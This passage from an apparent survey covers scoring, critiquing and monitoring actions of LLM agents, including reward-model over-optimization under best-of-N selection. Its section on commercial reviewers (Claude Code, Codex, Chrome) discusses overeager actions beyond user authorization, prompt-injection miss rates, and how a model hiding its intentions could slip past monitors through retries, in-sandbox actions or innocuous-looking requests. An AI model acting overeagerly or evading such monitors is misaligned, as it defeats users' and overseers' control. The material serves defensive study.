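Results are easier to interpret when the scorer selects among N sampled actions than they were under the mixture rule in the MACHIAVELLI trials. Picking one of the N at random gives the same action probabilities as sampling once, so an uninformative scorer leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. If the steered and unsteered agents sample in the same way, any gain or loss comes from the scorer.

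An operator could instead choose among complete runs. *AgentPRM* (2025) contrasts this with beam search, which scores several next actions at each step and continues from the best few. Both methods require an environment that the agent can copy or reset. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight. If the tickets are nonrefundable, nobody can pick the best attempt afterwards, so each action has to be chosen before the agent clicks.

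### A value model for single steps

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained scorers for two tasks. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated store and buys a product, and the reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the product matches the instructions. In HotPotQA, the agent looks up Wikipedia passages to answer a question and gets a reward of 1 or 0. Neither task rewards individual steps, so the researchers first had to work out which steps were good.

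For this, Zhai and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*. An agent built on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, samples five actions in a state, tries them, and plays on to the end. Each state's value V is the average final reward of the runs that passed through it, with a fixed negative reward for runs that reach the maximum length unfinished. In the next round, the search moves down the tree by choosing the state with the highest

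V(s) + √(η · ln N(parent) / N(s))

where N counts visits and η is 2. The second term sends the search to states it has rarely visited. The search ends after 30 rounds, or earlier if a run earns the full reward.

An action's value is then the value of the state it leads to. These values are somewhat higher than the base policy's own action values, because the search returns more often to promising branches. That may be an advantage, since the steered agent will also make better choices later in the run.

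Thirty rounds are too few for accurate values, so Zhai and colleagues use them only for ranking. They take the best run in the tree and pair its action at each step with the lowest-valued alternative. A second model, Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, learns from these pairs through a step-level version of DPO. Its score for an action is

score(a) = β · [ln P_trained(a) − ln P_reference(a)]

where the reference is the same model before this training and β is 0.1. If training has raised a click's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the click scores 0.1 · ln 3, or 0.11. When the agent is in use, it samples five actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score.

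Zhai and colleagues trained these scorers on Phi-3-mini's runs and then used them with three other agents as well. The table gives average rewards.

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop with scorer | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

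In WebShop, the four agents score between 0.30 and 0.58 without the scorer and between 0.60 and 0.64 with it, so the result there seems to depend more on the scorer than on the agent. The agents remain further apart in HotPotQA, perhaps because a scorer can pick the better search but can't supply an answer missing from all the candidates.

Each test had only 100 questions, so the HotPotQA gains of four and six questions for Llama and GPT-4-turbo could easily be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of the other agents to states and actions that Phi-3-mini's runs didn't cover. GPT-4o-mini did score 0.46 instead of 0.44 with a scorer trained on its own runs, but that is a difference of only two questions.

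The best evidence that the scores themselves matter is a comparison of two scorers using the same agent and the same number of candidates. In WebShop, the agent reached 0.61 with the scorer trained on step-level labels and 0.50 with one trained on preferences between whole runs. Increasing the number of candidates from three to five raised the result from 0.50 to 0.61, but seven candidates raised it only to 0.63.

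Selection also did better than the fine-tuned versions of Phi-3-mini, the best of which scored 0.53 in WebShop and 0.27 in HotPotQA. In WebShop it also beat a method that scored 0.50 by completing five runs and keeping the one with the highest true reward. Choosing among complete runs generally needs more samples. Step-level selection still generates about five times as many tokens as the agent alone, and scoring requires further computation.

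### Process reward models for websites and code

A model that scores intermediate steps is called a *process reward model*. Zhai and colleagues need a separate one for each task, but Kim and colleagues trained theirs, Web-Shepherd, for websites in general. Its training data contains about 40,000 pairs of actions. Each pair compares an action that a person took while demonstrating a task on a real website with an alternative proposed by one of several models, and the person's action is labeled as preferred.

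Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, such as finding the product and applying a filter. For each candidate action it writes a short assessment, then estimates whether each subgoal is complete or in progress:

score(a) = (1/L) · Σ [P(complete) + 0.5 · P(in progress)]

The sum is over the L subgoals. If the first of four subgoals is certainly complete, the second is certainly in progress, and the others haven't started, the score is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

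Kim and colleagues tested it on WebArena-lite, 165 tasks on simulated websites, with five candidate actions at each step. Here are the numbers of completed tasks for two agents and several scorers:

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (23.6%) | 52 (31.5%) |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 26 (15.8%) | not tested |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 40 (24.2%) | 44 (26.7%) |
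| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 53 (32.1%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 57 (34.5%) | 65 (39.4%) |

With the larger Web-Shepherd, the weaker agent completed 18 more tasks and the stronger one 13 more. If the runs are independent, differences this large would arise by chance about 3% and 13% of the time, respectively. The comparison between scorers is more convincing. The weaker agent completed 31 more tasks with Web-Shepherd than with the judge without a checklist, given the same number of candidates.

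The agent also did worse with that judge than with no judge. Picking actions at random should have left it near 39 tasks, so the judge must have picked worse actions more often than chance, unless the unsteered agent sampled its actions more conservatively.

Web-Shepherd's advantage over prompted GPT-4o-mini was much larger on recorded data than in live use. Given one expert action and four rejected ones, the larger Web-Shepherd ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85% of WebArena runs, compared with at most 15% for GPT-4o-mini. In live use, the gap was 10 to 13 points. The recorded test always includes a good action, but five actions sampled from a weak agent may all be bad. Web-Shepherd also makes mistakes that matter more in live use. It gave low scores to scrolling when the next screen held the answer, and its checklist sometimes included a filter that the website didn't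 have.

Cost is one reason to train a small scorer. Kim and colleagues estimate that a tree search with GPT-4o over all 812 WebArena tasks costs about $14,000, or $17 per task. Scoring with Web-Shepherd costs roughly a tenth as much as with GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as with GPT-4o, though the agent still has to write five actions instead of one.

Later systems keep this basic design but change what the scorer receives. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a checklist scorer inside a tree search and relies only on what the agent can observe, since a site's database and the browser's cookies may be hidden. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives the scorer a prediction of the page each candidate action would lead to. Ranking improved with the rest of the training unchanged, so the prediction added useful information, as a world model can for a robot.

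Running all of a project's tests for feedback after every tentative step would take a coding agent too long. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) instead writes a rubric for each reported bug without access to the solution. A scorer using this rubric ranks runs during training, then guides the trained agent by scoring the run so far with each candidate action added. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) presents process reward models for code as a lighter alternative to reinforcement learning.

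*GAIA* (2026) does something similar for agents that operate a computer screen. Its critic learns from right and wrong actions of real agents, checks new actions before they run, and then trains again on the data it has collected. Its guidance improved agents based on GPT-4o and UI-TARS. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf model to pick an action, without any value training. Kim and colleagues' results show that this approach can fail, though their judge was a small model from 2024.

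### Critics that interrupt the agent

A critic can also review the single action that the agent proposes and either allow it or send it back. The simplest checks need no judgment about goals. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a check that rejects ill-formed commands, such as those with an option that the installed version of a tool doesn't support. This is most useful when the bad command would fail silently, because the agent would have no error message to react to.

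Other critics write comments, which makes them similar to prompting. The critic in *CAST* (2026) flags 33.2% of an agent's tool calls as unsuitable. The paper presents this as a sign that the critic isn't too pessimistic, but whether it is depends on how many of the calls were actually wrong. In *Opera* (2026), which reviews coding agents, fewer than a third of reviews produce a proposed comment in nearly all settings, and the weakest agent draws the most comments on two of three benchmarks.

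*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) explains why a good critic can still do harm. Let p be the share of runs that fail without a critic, r the chance that intervening rescues a failing run, and d the chance that it ruins a successful one. The success rate changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). With r = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. An agent that fails 60% of the time gains 10 points, and an agent that fails 20% of the time loses 10. The paper found that the same critic mildly helped one model and badly damaged another, and that the damage depended on how the agent coped with interruptions more than on the critic's accuracy. The prompted judge of Kim and colleagues fits the pattern, with one task gained for the weaker agent and eight lost for the stronger one.

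Selection may be less disruptive than written feedback because the agent doesn't have to interpret criticism. When Kim and colleagues had the GPT-4o-mini agent revise its actions using Web-Shepherd's written feedback, it completed 46 tasks. It completed 57 with selection based on Web-Shepherd's scores, though selection also used more candidates.

Calling a critic that rarely changes the agent's action also wastes computation. *Selective Critique* calls its critic only when the expected benefit justifies the extra computation. This benefit is the product of the chance that the agent's action is wrong, the chance ρ that the critic corrects it, and the average gain γ from a correction. If these are 20%, 50% and 0.3, a call raises expected reward by 0.2 · 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.03. The best amount of checking also varies between agents. *CAST* found that its own fine-tuned agents resisted the critic's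 feedback less than other agents did.

### Values inside the agent

An agent may choose badly even when its activations contain enough information to choose well. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in three language models. They used a *probe*, a simple linear formula applied to a network's hidden state, to predict which action is better.

Luo and colleagues used two environments, Grid and WebShop. In Grid, the agent has to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map but sees only the four neighboring cells and what it has already discovered. The correct move is the one that leaves the shortest path to the goal on the map known so far, with undiscovered cells counted as free. In WebShop, the probe compares products that the agent could click. The researchers determined which product was better by letting the agent continue 40 times from each one and averaging the rewards.

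The percentages below are shares of all the decisions in each test.

| Environment | Agent | Agent right | Probe right | Agent wrong, probe right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 84.3% | 43.9% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 82.3% | 39.8% |
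| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 80.2% | 39.8% |

In 34% to 58% of all Grid states, the agent chose wrongly while the probe was right. Among the states where the agent chose wrongly, the probe was right at least 95% of the time in Grid and 79% to 89% of the time in WebShop.

Unlike the feedback models in the other trials, the probe is internal and requires access to the agent's activations. But the result suggests that action selection could improve a lot. In Grid, all four moves are always on the list, so a scorer as accurate as the probe could correct nearly every wrong choice. External scorers may be able to come close. The WebShop scorer of Zhai and colleagues, which had no access to any agent's activations, ranked 83% of its test pairs correctly. This is about the same share as the probe, although the pairs were different.

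Looping may account for part of the gap. The smallest agent repeated a back-and-forth pattern in 81% of its Grid runs, and if the test counts every visit, it can count the same mistake many times. The probe also had training that the agent lacked. In Grid, its labels came from a path-finding program, which an operator could use to choose the moves directly.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the agents use the information. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. A different edit, learned from how hidden states naturally change when action values change, worked better. On 100 Grid maps, it raised successes from 14 to 30 for the smallest agent, from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59 to 68 for the largest agent. WebShop rewards rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

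These gains are modest for a probe that is right 98% of the time. The edit only nudges the agent, which often keeps its original choice. Always executing the probe's top-ranked move would test the value of selection more directly. The Grid controller already does this when the agent proposes a move into a known obstacle or off the map, so some of the improvement may come from selection.

### Reviewers in commercial agents

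Deployed agents mostly use a second model to stop harmful actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Other actions go through a fast yes-or-no filter, and if it flags one, the same model reasons about it at greater length before deciding.

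The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier for a dangerous action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it through tool output. Leaving this material out also improved results on a test of *overeager* actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorized, such as deleting branches on a shared server when the user asked only to clean up old branches.

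Since the second stage reviews only what the first stage flags, it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On 10,000 real tool calls, it cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission.

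People may be worse than the classifier at stopping dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Among real sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

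OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that gives or refuses this approval. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer only replaces the person who would have decided and doesn't widen the sandbox.

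The published error rates come from very different tests:

| Agent | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Claude Code | Attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% | – |
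| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads. The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and it rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these extra misses weren't serious enough to block. The 7% for Claude Code is the rate after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, down from 12%.

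An outside test found much worse results. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account on besthub.dev, reports that researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up branches. The system let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. The count covers all of the agent's actions, so it may include file edits that never reach the classifier. The tasks also target the classifier's known weakness, deciding what the user has authorized.

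Google's browser agent in Chrome has a similar reviewer, the User Alignment Critic. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) explains that the critic receives only a description of each proposed action, not the web page's content, and rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google has not published a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for it.

In all three products, a refused agent can try something else. Most false alarms therefore lead only to another attempt, but a harmful plan also gets several chances to get through. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each harmful action, an agent that tried three would get at least one through 43% of the time. Claude Code returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex also stops after repeated refusals. Neither limit prevents harm from actions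 that need no approval. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks, or write a request that looks harmless.

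## Tests with wrong, sparse or over-trusted feedback

Feedback that is right only 55% of the time can be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on the rule that applies it. When Griffith and colleagues gave such feedback to an agent learning a small version of Pac-Man, one rule left its results almost unchanged, while another lost more than eight times as much reward as perfect feedback had gained. Better feedback can also fail if an agent uses it to pick from too many candidates. On one set of reasoning problems, picking the top-scored of 512 answers gave 1.7% accuracy, while picking from fewer answers had reached 17.3%.

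### Advice that fades

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to combine a trainer's approval with an agent's own learning. They tested these on mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used two models that predicted a trainer's approval of each action, each learned from the positive and negative feedback one person had given while watching an agent. One model came from a middling trainer and the other from the best of 19.

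Action biasing, which adds the feedback model's weighted prediction to the action values only when the agent is choosing an action, earned the most reward over a run with both the best trainer's model and the middling trainer's model. Control sharing, which lets the feedback model choose the action with some probability, came second. Several methods beat both the unaided agent and the feedback model alone when they used the middling trainer's model, but only action biasing and control sharing earned more over a run than the best trainer's model did alone.

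*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and tested a range of steering strengths. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and they tolerated a poorly chosen strength better than methods that changed the reward or the agent's learning updates. This is encouraging for steering, which changes only the choice of action.

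But these agents were still learning, so they could gradually correct the effects of bad advice, and the advice itself faded. In the 2010 trials, its weight fell by 2% after each attempt at the task, so about 13% remained after 100 attempts and practically nothing after 500. An agent with fixed parameters can't make such corrections, and its steering strength usually stays the same while the system runs.

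### Feedback that is often wrong

Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher so they could set the error rate. After each action, the teacher gave a "right" or "wrong" label with probability L, and the label was correct with probability C. The Pac-Man board had 5 × 5 cells, two food pellets and one ghost. In Frogger, the agent had to cross a 4 × 4 board with two cars and two water hazards. Each agent learned for 300 games, and the results are averages over 500 such runs.

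The table compares three older methods with the version of the product rule that uses C to set how much the labels count. A score of 0 matches the unaided agent, and 1 is apparently the best possible result. The paper's own table swaps the settings of the second and third kinds of feedback, but its text makes clear which results belong to each kind.

| Feedback | Game | Product rule | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
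|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
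| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Rare but correct feedback helped less than frequent feedback, but it never pushed an agent below the unaided one. Frequent wrong feedback did.

The settings of control sharing probably explain its collapse. Each label raised the weight of the feedback by 1, and at a weight of 1 the feedback alone chose the action. The weight fell by only 0.001 per time step. With a label after every action, the agent must have followed nearly random advice for much of the run. Under the product rule, a single "right" label with C = 0.55 raises the estimated chance that an action is best only from 0.50 to 0.55. A hundred labels on the best action include on average ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, which raises the estimate to 0.88. Weak evidence can add up, but it takes many labels to outweigh what the agent has learned.

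The comparison favored the product rule by giving it the true value of C, while the other methods kept the settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect feedback. In a separate test, they varied the size of the reward that each label counted for under action biasing. In Pac-Man, a large value helped when 80% of labels were correct, but it made the agent perform far worse than the unaided one when 55% were correct. The right steering strength therefore depends on how reliable the feedback is, so a designer who hasn't measured the reliability has to guess the strength.

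The estimate of the labels' reliability, C, doesn't have to be exact. With half of all actions labeled and 80% of the labels correct, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. Overestimating is still risky, because at C = 1 a single uncontradicted "wrong" label gives an action zero probability. Griffith and colleagues warn that this can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare and nothing corrects the mistake.

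On a 6 × 6 Frogger board with four cars and more than 33,000 states, the product rule still helped, but the other three methods had almost no effect. Their settings made the advice fade too soon for a game that takes much longer to learn.

### When the teacher stays silent

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested the same product rule with 26 people. Each person watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, people pressed neither key about 30% of the time. The researchers then trained agents to play the game with the help of these labels, assuming 70% of them were correct. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

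| Source of labels | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means a good move | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means a bad move | 459 | 410 |

The simulated teacher did worse than people, although it had learned a strategy that always wins. It marked any move outside that strategy as wrong, even if the move belonged to another winning strategy, whereas people approved of several ways to win. Such errors aren't random, so more labels from the same teacher would repeat them. The product rule's formula assumes that errors are independent, so each repetition would increase its confidence in the wrong label.

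Counting silence as approval improved learning, even with labels from people who had been told that silence would mean a bad move. This may be due more to the videos than to the teachers. The recorded moves were better than random ones, and labeling all of them "good" worked better than labeling all of them "bad".

When a feedback model gives no score for an action, the steering system must decide whether to treat the action as approved. Doing so makes sense if the base policy usually acts well, but less sense for agents like those in the MACHIAVELLI games, which committed more violations than random play.

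### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

Random errors partly cancel out when a rule adds up many labels, but choosing the highest score favors candidates that were overrated. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

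Suppose that one candidate in 100 is bad but gets the highest score. Best-of-N selection picks a bad candidate whenever the draws include one, which has probability

1 − 0.99^N

This probability is 5% for five draws, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200, even if the scorer is exactly right about the other 99% of candidates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that the probability can approach certainty as the number of draws, N, grows, even if bad candidates are extremely rare and the scorer's average error is tiny.

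Under exponential reweighting, the size of the mistake matters as well. If the bad candidate scores 1 point more than all the others, its probability rises from 1% to 2.7% with a steering strength of 1, and to 60% with a strength of 5. If it scores only 0.01 points more, its probability stays close to 1% at either strength. Best-of-N selection ignores the size of the lead, so it picks the bad candidate in both cases.

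### Measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters set the standard for good answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. The small models then picked answers, and the large one graded them.

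For best-of-N selection, the average improvement in the grade followed a simple curve:

R = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β depend on the small model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

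With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (chosen here for illustration), 16 draws give an improvement of 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 draws and is still 0.95 at 1,000. Distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so most of the benefit comes from the first few draws and the decline after the peak is slow.

Larger scorers and more training data gave better results, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger base policy gained less from selection, but its grade peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues think the grade falls after the peak mainly because strong selection favors answers unlike those the scorer learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

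Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons that the scorer learned from and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Moving further from the base policy than about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, can't help much because the scorer contains no more information. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The measured peaks followed √(log M) closely for both best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%.

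The formula still fitted well when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but that noise was independent across comparisons. A labeler who repeats the same mistake, as the simulated Pac-Man teacher did, would be a harder case.

In both studies, one reward model defines the truth for others, so the results don't count mistakes that the models share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. The decline therefore also occurs when answers are checked against known solutions instead of graded by another model.

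### A filter followed by a ranking

Many systems first reject unsafe candidates with a classifier and then choose the highest-scoring candidate that remains. Wachi and colleagues simulated this method with a filter that passed 39% of candidates that were safe and 1% that were unsafe, and rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates that passed had lower true value than the safe ones, but the errors in their scores were five times as large. With one draw, the system chose an unsafe candidate 2.3% of the time when any candidate passed. With 8,192 draws, it did so 99.96% of the time. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the rate near its one-draw level, so choosing by score caused the increase.

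They then tested real language models on 714 prompts from collections designed to elicit harmful answers. They drew up to 256 answers per prompt, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was unsafe. The rate of unsafe answers rose much less than in the simulation, from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When a different reward model ranked the same answers after the same filter, the rate fell to 6.8%.

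At 256 draws, only 1.6 percentage points of either rate came from prompts where no safe answer had passed the filter. In the remaining cases, a safe answer had passed, but an unsafe one outscored it. A designer who combines a veto with best-of-N selection therefore needs to test how the ranking model scores the unsafe candidates that the veto misses. The veto's error rate alone can't show whether more draws will make the system safer or more dangerous.

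### Fewer draws and softer choices

The simplest remedy is a smaller N, which often reduces performance only slightly, judging by the curve of Gao and colleagues. The best N depends on the scorer and the task, but Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm can calculate it from sample candidates that have both the scorer's ratings and true ratings. They describe this as a one-time calibration, but a designer would presumably have to repeat it for a new base policy or a new kind of task.

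HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N, the number of candidates drawn, grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the scorer's ranking and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for the rest. The average true reward is then 0.45 for one draw, 0.76 for four, 0.13 for 50 and 0.99 for 5,000, so it turns twice. The theorem holds if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, which may be the usual pattern. But it's safer to check the whole range of N than to assume there is only one peak.

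Another remedy is to soften the final choice. *Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and reweights them exponentially. It becomes ordinary best-of-N selection when the steering strength λ is very large.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N, in which λ sets how strongly the scorer steers selection, with a scorer that was exactly right except that it ranked its top 5% of answers in reverse order. With about 50 or more draws, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. With trained reward models, soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. When a scorer was always at odds with the true reward, the best λ was 0, so calibration effectively turned the steering off.

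They also propose drawing a random number of candidates, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and taking the best. This very closely approximates exponential reweighting, and the designer only has to set the average number of draws.

Softening selection reduces the influence of good rankings as well as bad ones. Wachi and colleagues applied the linear reweighting rule of Huang and colleagues to the answers that passed their filter. This rule limits how much selection can favor unsafe answers, no matter how large N is. With their first reward model, it kept the rate of unsafe choices closer to its starting level. With their second reward model, which mostly ranked safe answers higher, the rule chose an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N selection.

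### Unfamiliar candidates and unfamiliar states

Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual. To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from typical answers. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike those it has seen, so its prediction error serves as the penalty:

adjusted score = score − λ · (prediction error)

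The network learns only from the base policy's answers, without correctness labels. Yu and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at 512 draws, in percent.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
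|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the familiar problems, the penalty prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, it recovered only part of the loss, and ignoring the reward model worked best. Penalizing individual answers is not enough when the reward model is unreliable on the whole task.

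Part of the penalty's gain may come from catching formatting errors. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer lacked the required final line, which most typical answers contain. An agent's bad actions rarely have such an obvious mark. Larger networks predicted the features more accurately but prevented less of the decline, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

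For an agent, such a penalty favors actions the base policy often takes. This is useful if the base policy is mostly right and the scorer occasionally makes wild mistakes. It would be counterproductive for an agent trained only for points in the MACHIAVELLI games, because that agent routinely commits violations, so a harmless alternative may look unusual.

Ensembles are another way to lower doubtful scores. Several models score each candidate, and the system uses their average or lowest score, so a bad candidate wins only if most or all of the models overrate it. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that reduce over-optimization. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who conclude in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Models trained on the same labels are likely to share some mistakes, and an ensemble can't correct those.

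Knox and Stone's 2012 system instead lowers the steering strength wherever feedback has been scarce. It divides the possible states into overlapping regions and gives each a number between 0 and 1, which rises when the trainer gives feedback in that region and decays when training stops. In an illustration, the feedback model has 90% of its full influence in a recently trained region and 5% in a distant one, where the agent mostly follows its own policy. Each version of the experiment had only three runs, but both steering methods beat the unaided agent on both tasks. A similar method might have worked on BigBench-Hard, where the scorer should have had less weight overall.

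Scorers for agents have still worked under milder changes, such as new games for the MACHIAVELLI classifiers and different lighting for Yang and colleagues' robot critic. But neither system searched extensively for high scores, so these results don't show what would happen with hundreds of candidates.

### Long tasks

Best-of-N selection makes risk add up faster over a run, because every extra draw at every step is another chance to find a bad candidate. With one bad candidate in 100, the chance of at least one bad action in T steps is

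1 − 0.99^(N · T)

Twenty steps with five draws each therefore carry the same 63% risk as a single choice among 100 candidates, compared with 18% for 20 steps under the base policy. If only one candidate in 10,000 is bad, an agent with five draws per step can take about 100 steps before the risk passes 5%. So a value of N that looks safe in a test of single decisions may be far too large for a task with hundreds of steps.

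This calculation assumes that bad candidates are equally common at every step, although steering can lead the agent to states where the scorer is less reliable. The theory of Wachi and colleagues covers choosing among complete runs that the agent sampled independently, but not planning or search in which earlier scores influence later candidates. They suspect that such methods amplify a filter's mistakes more, because each step moves the agent further towards whatever the scorer overrates.
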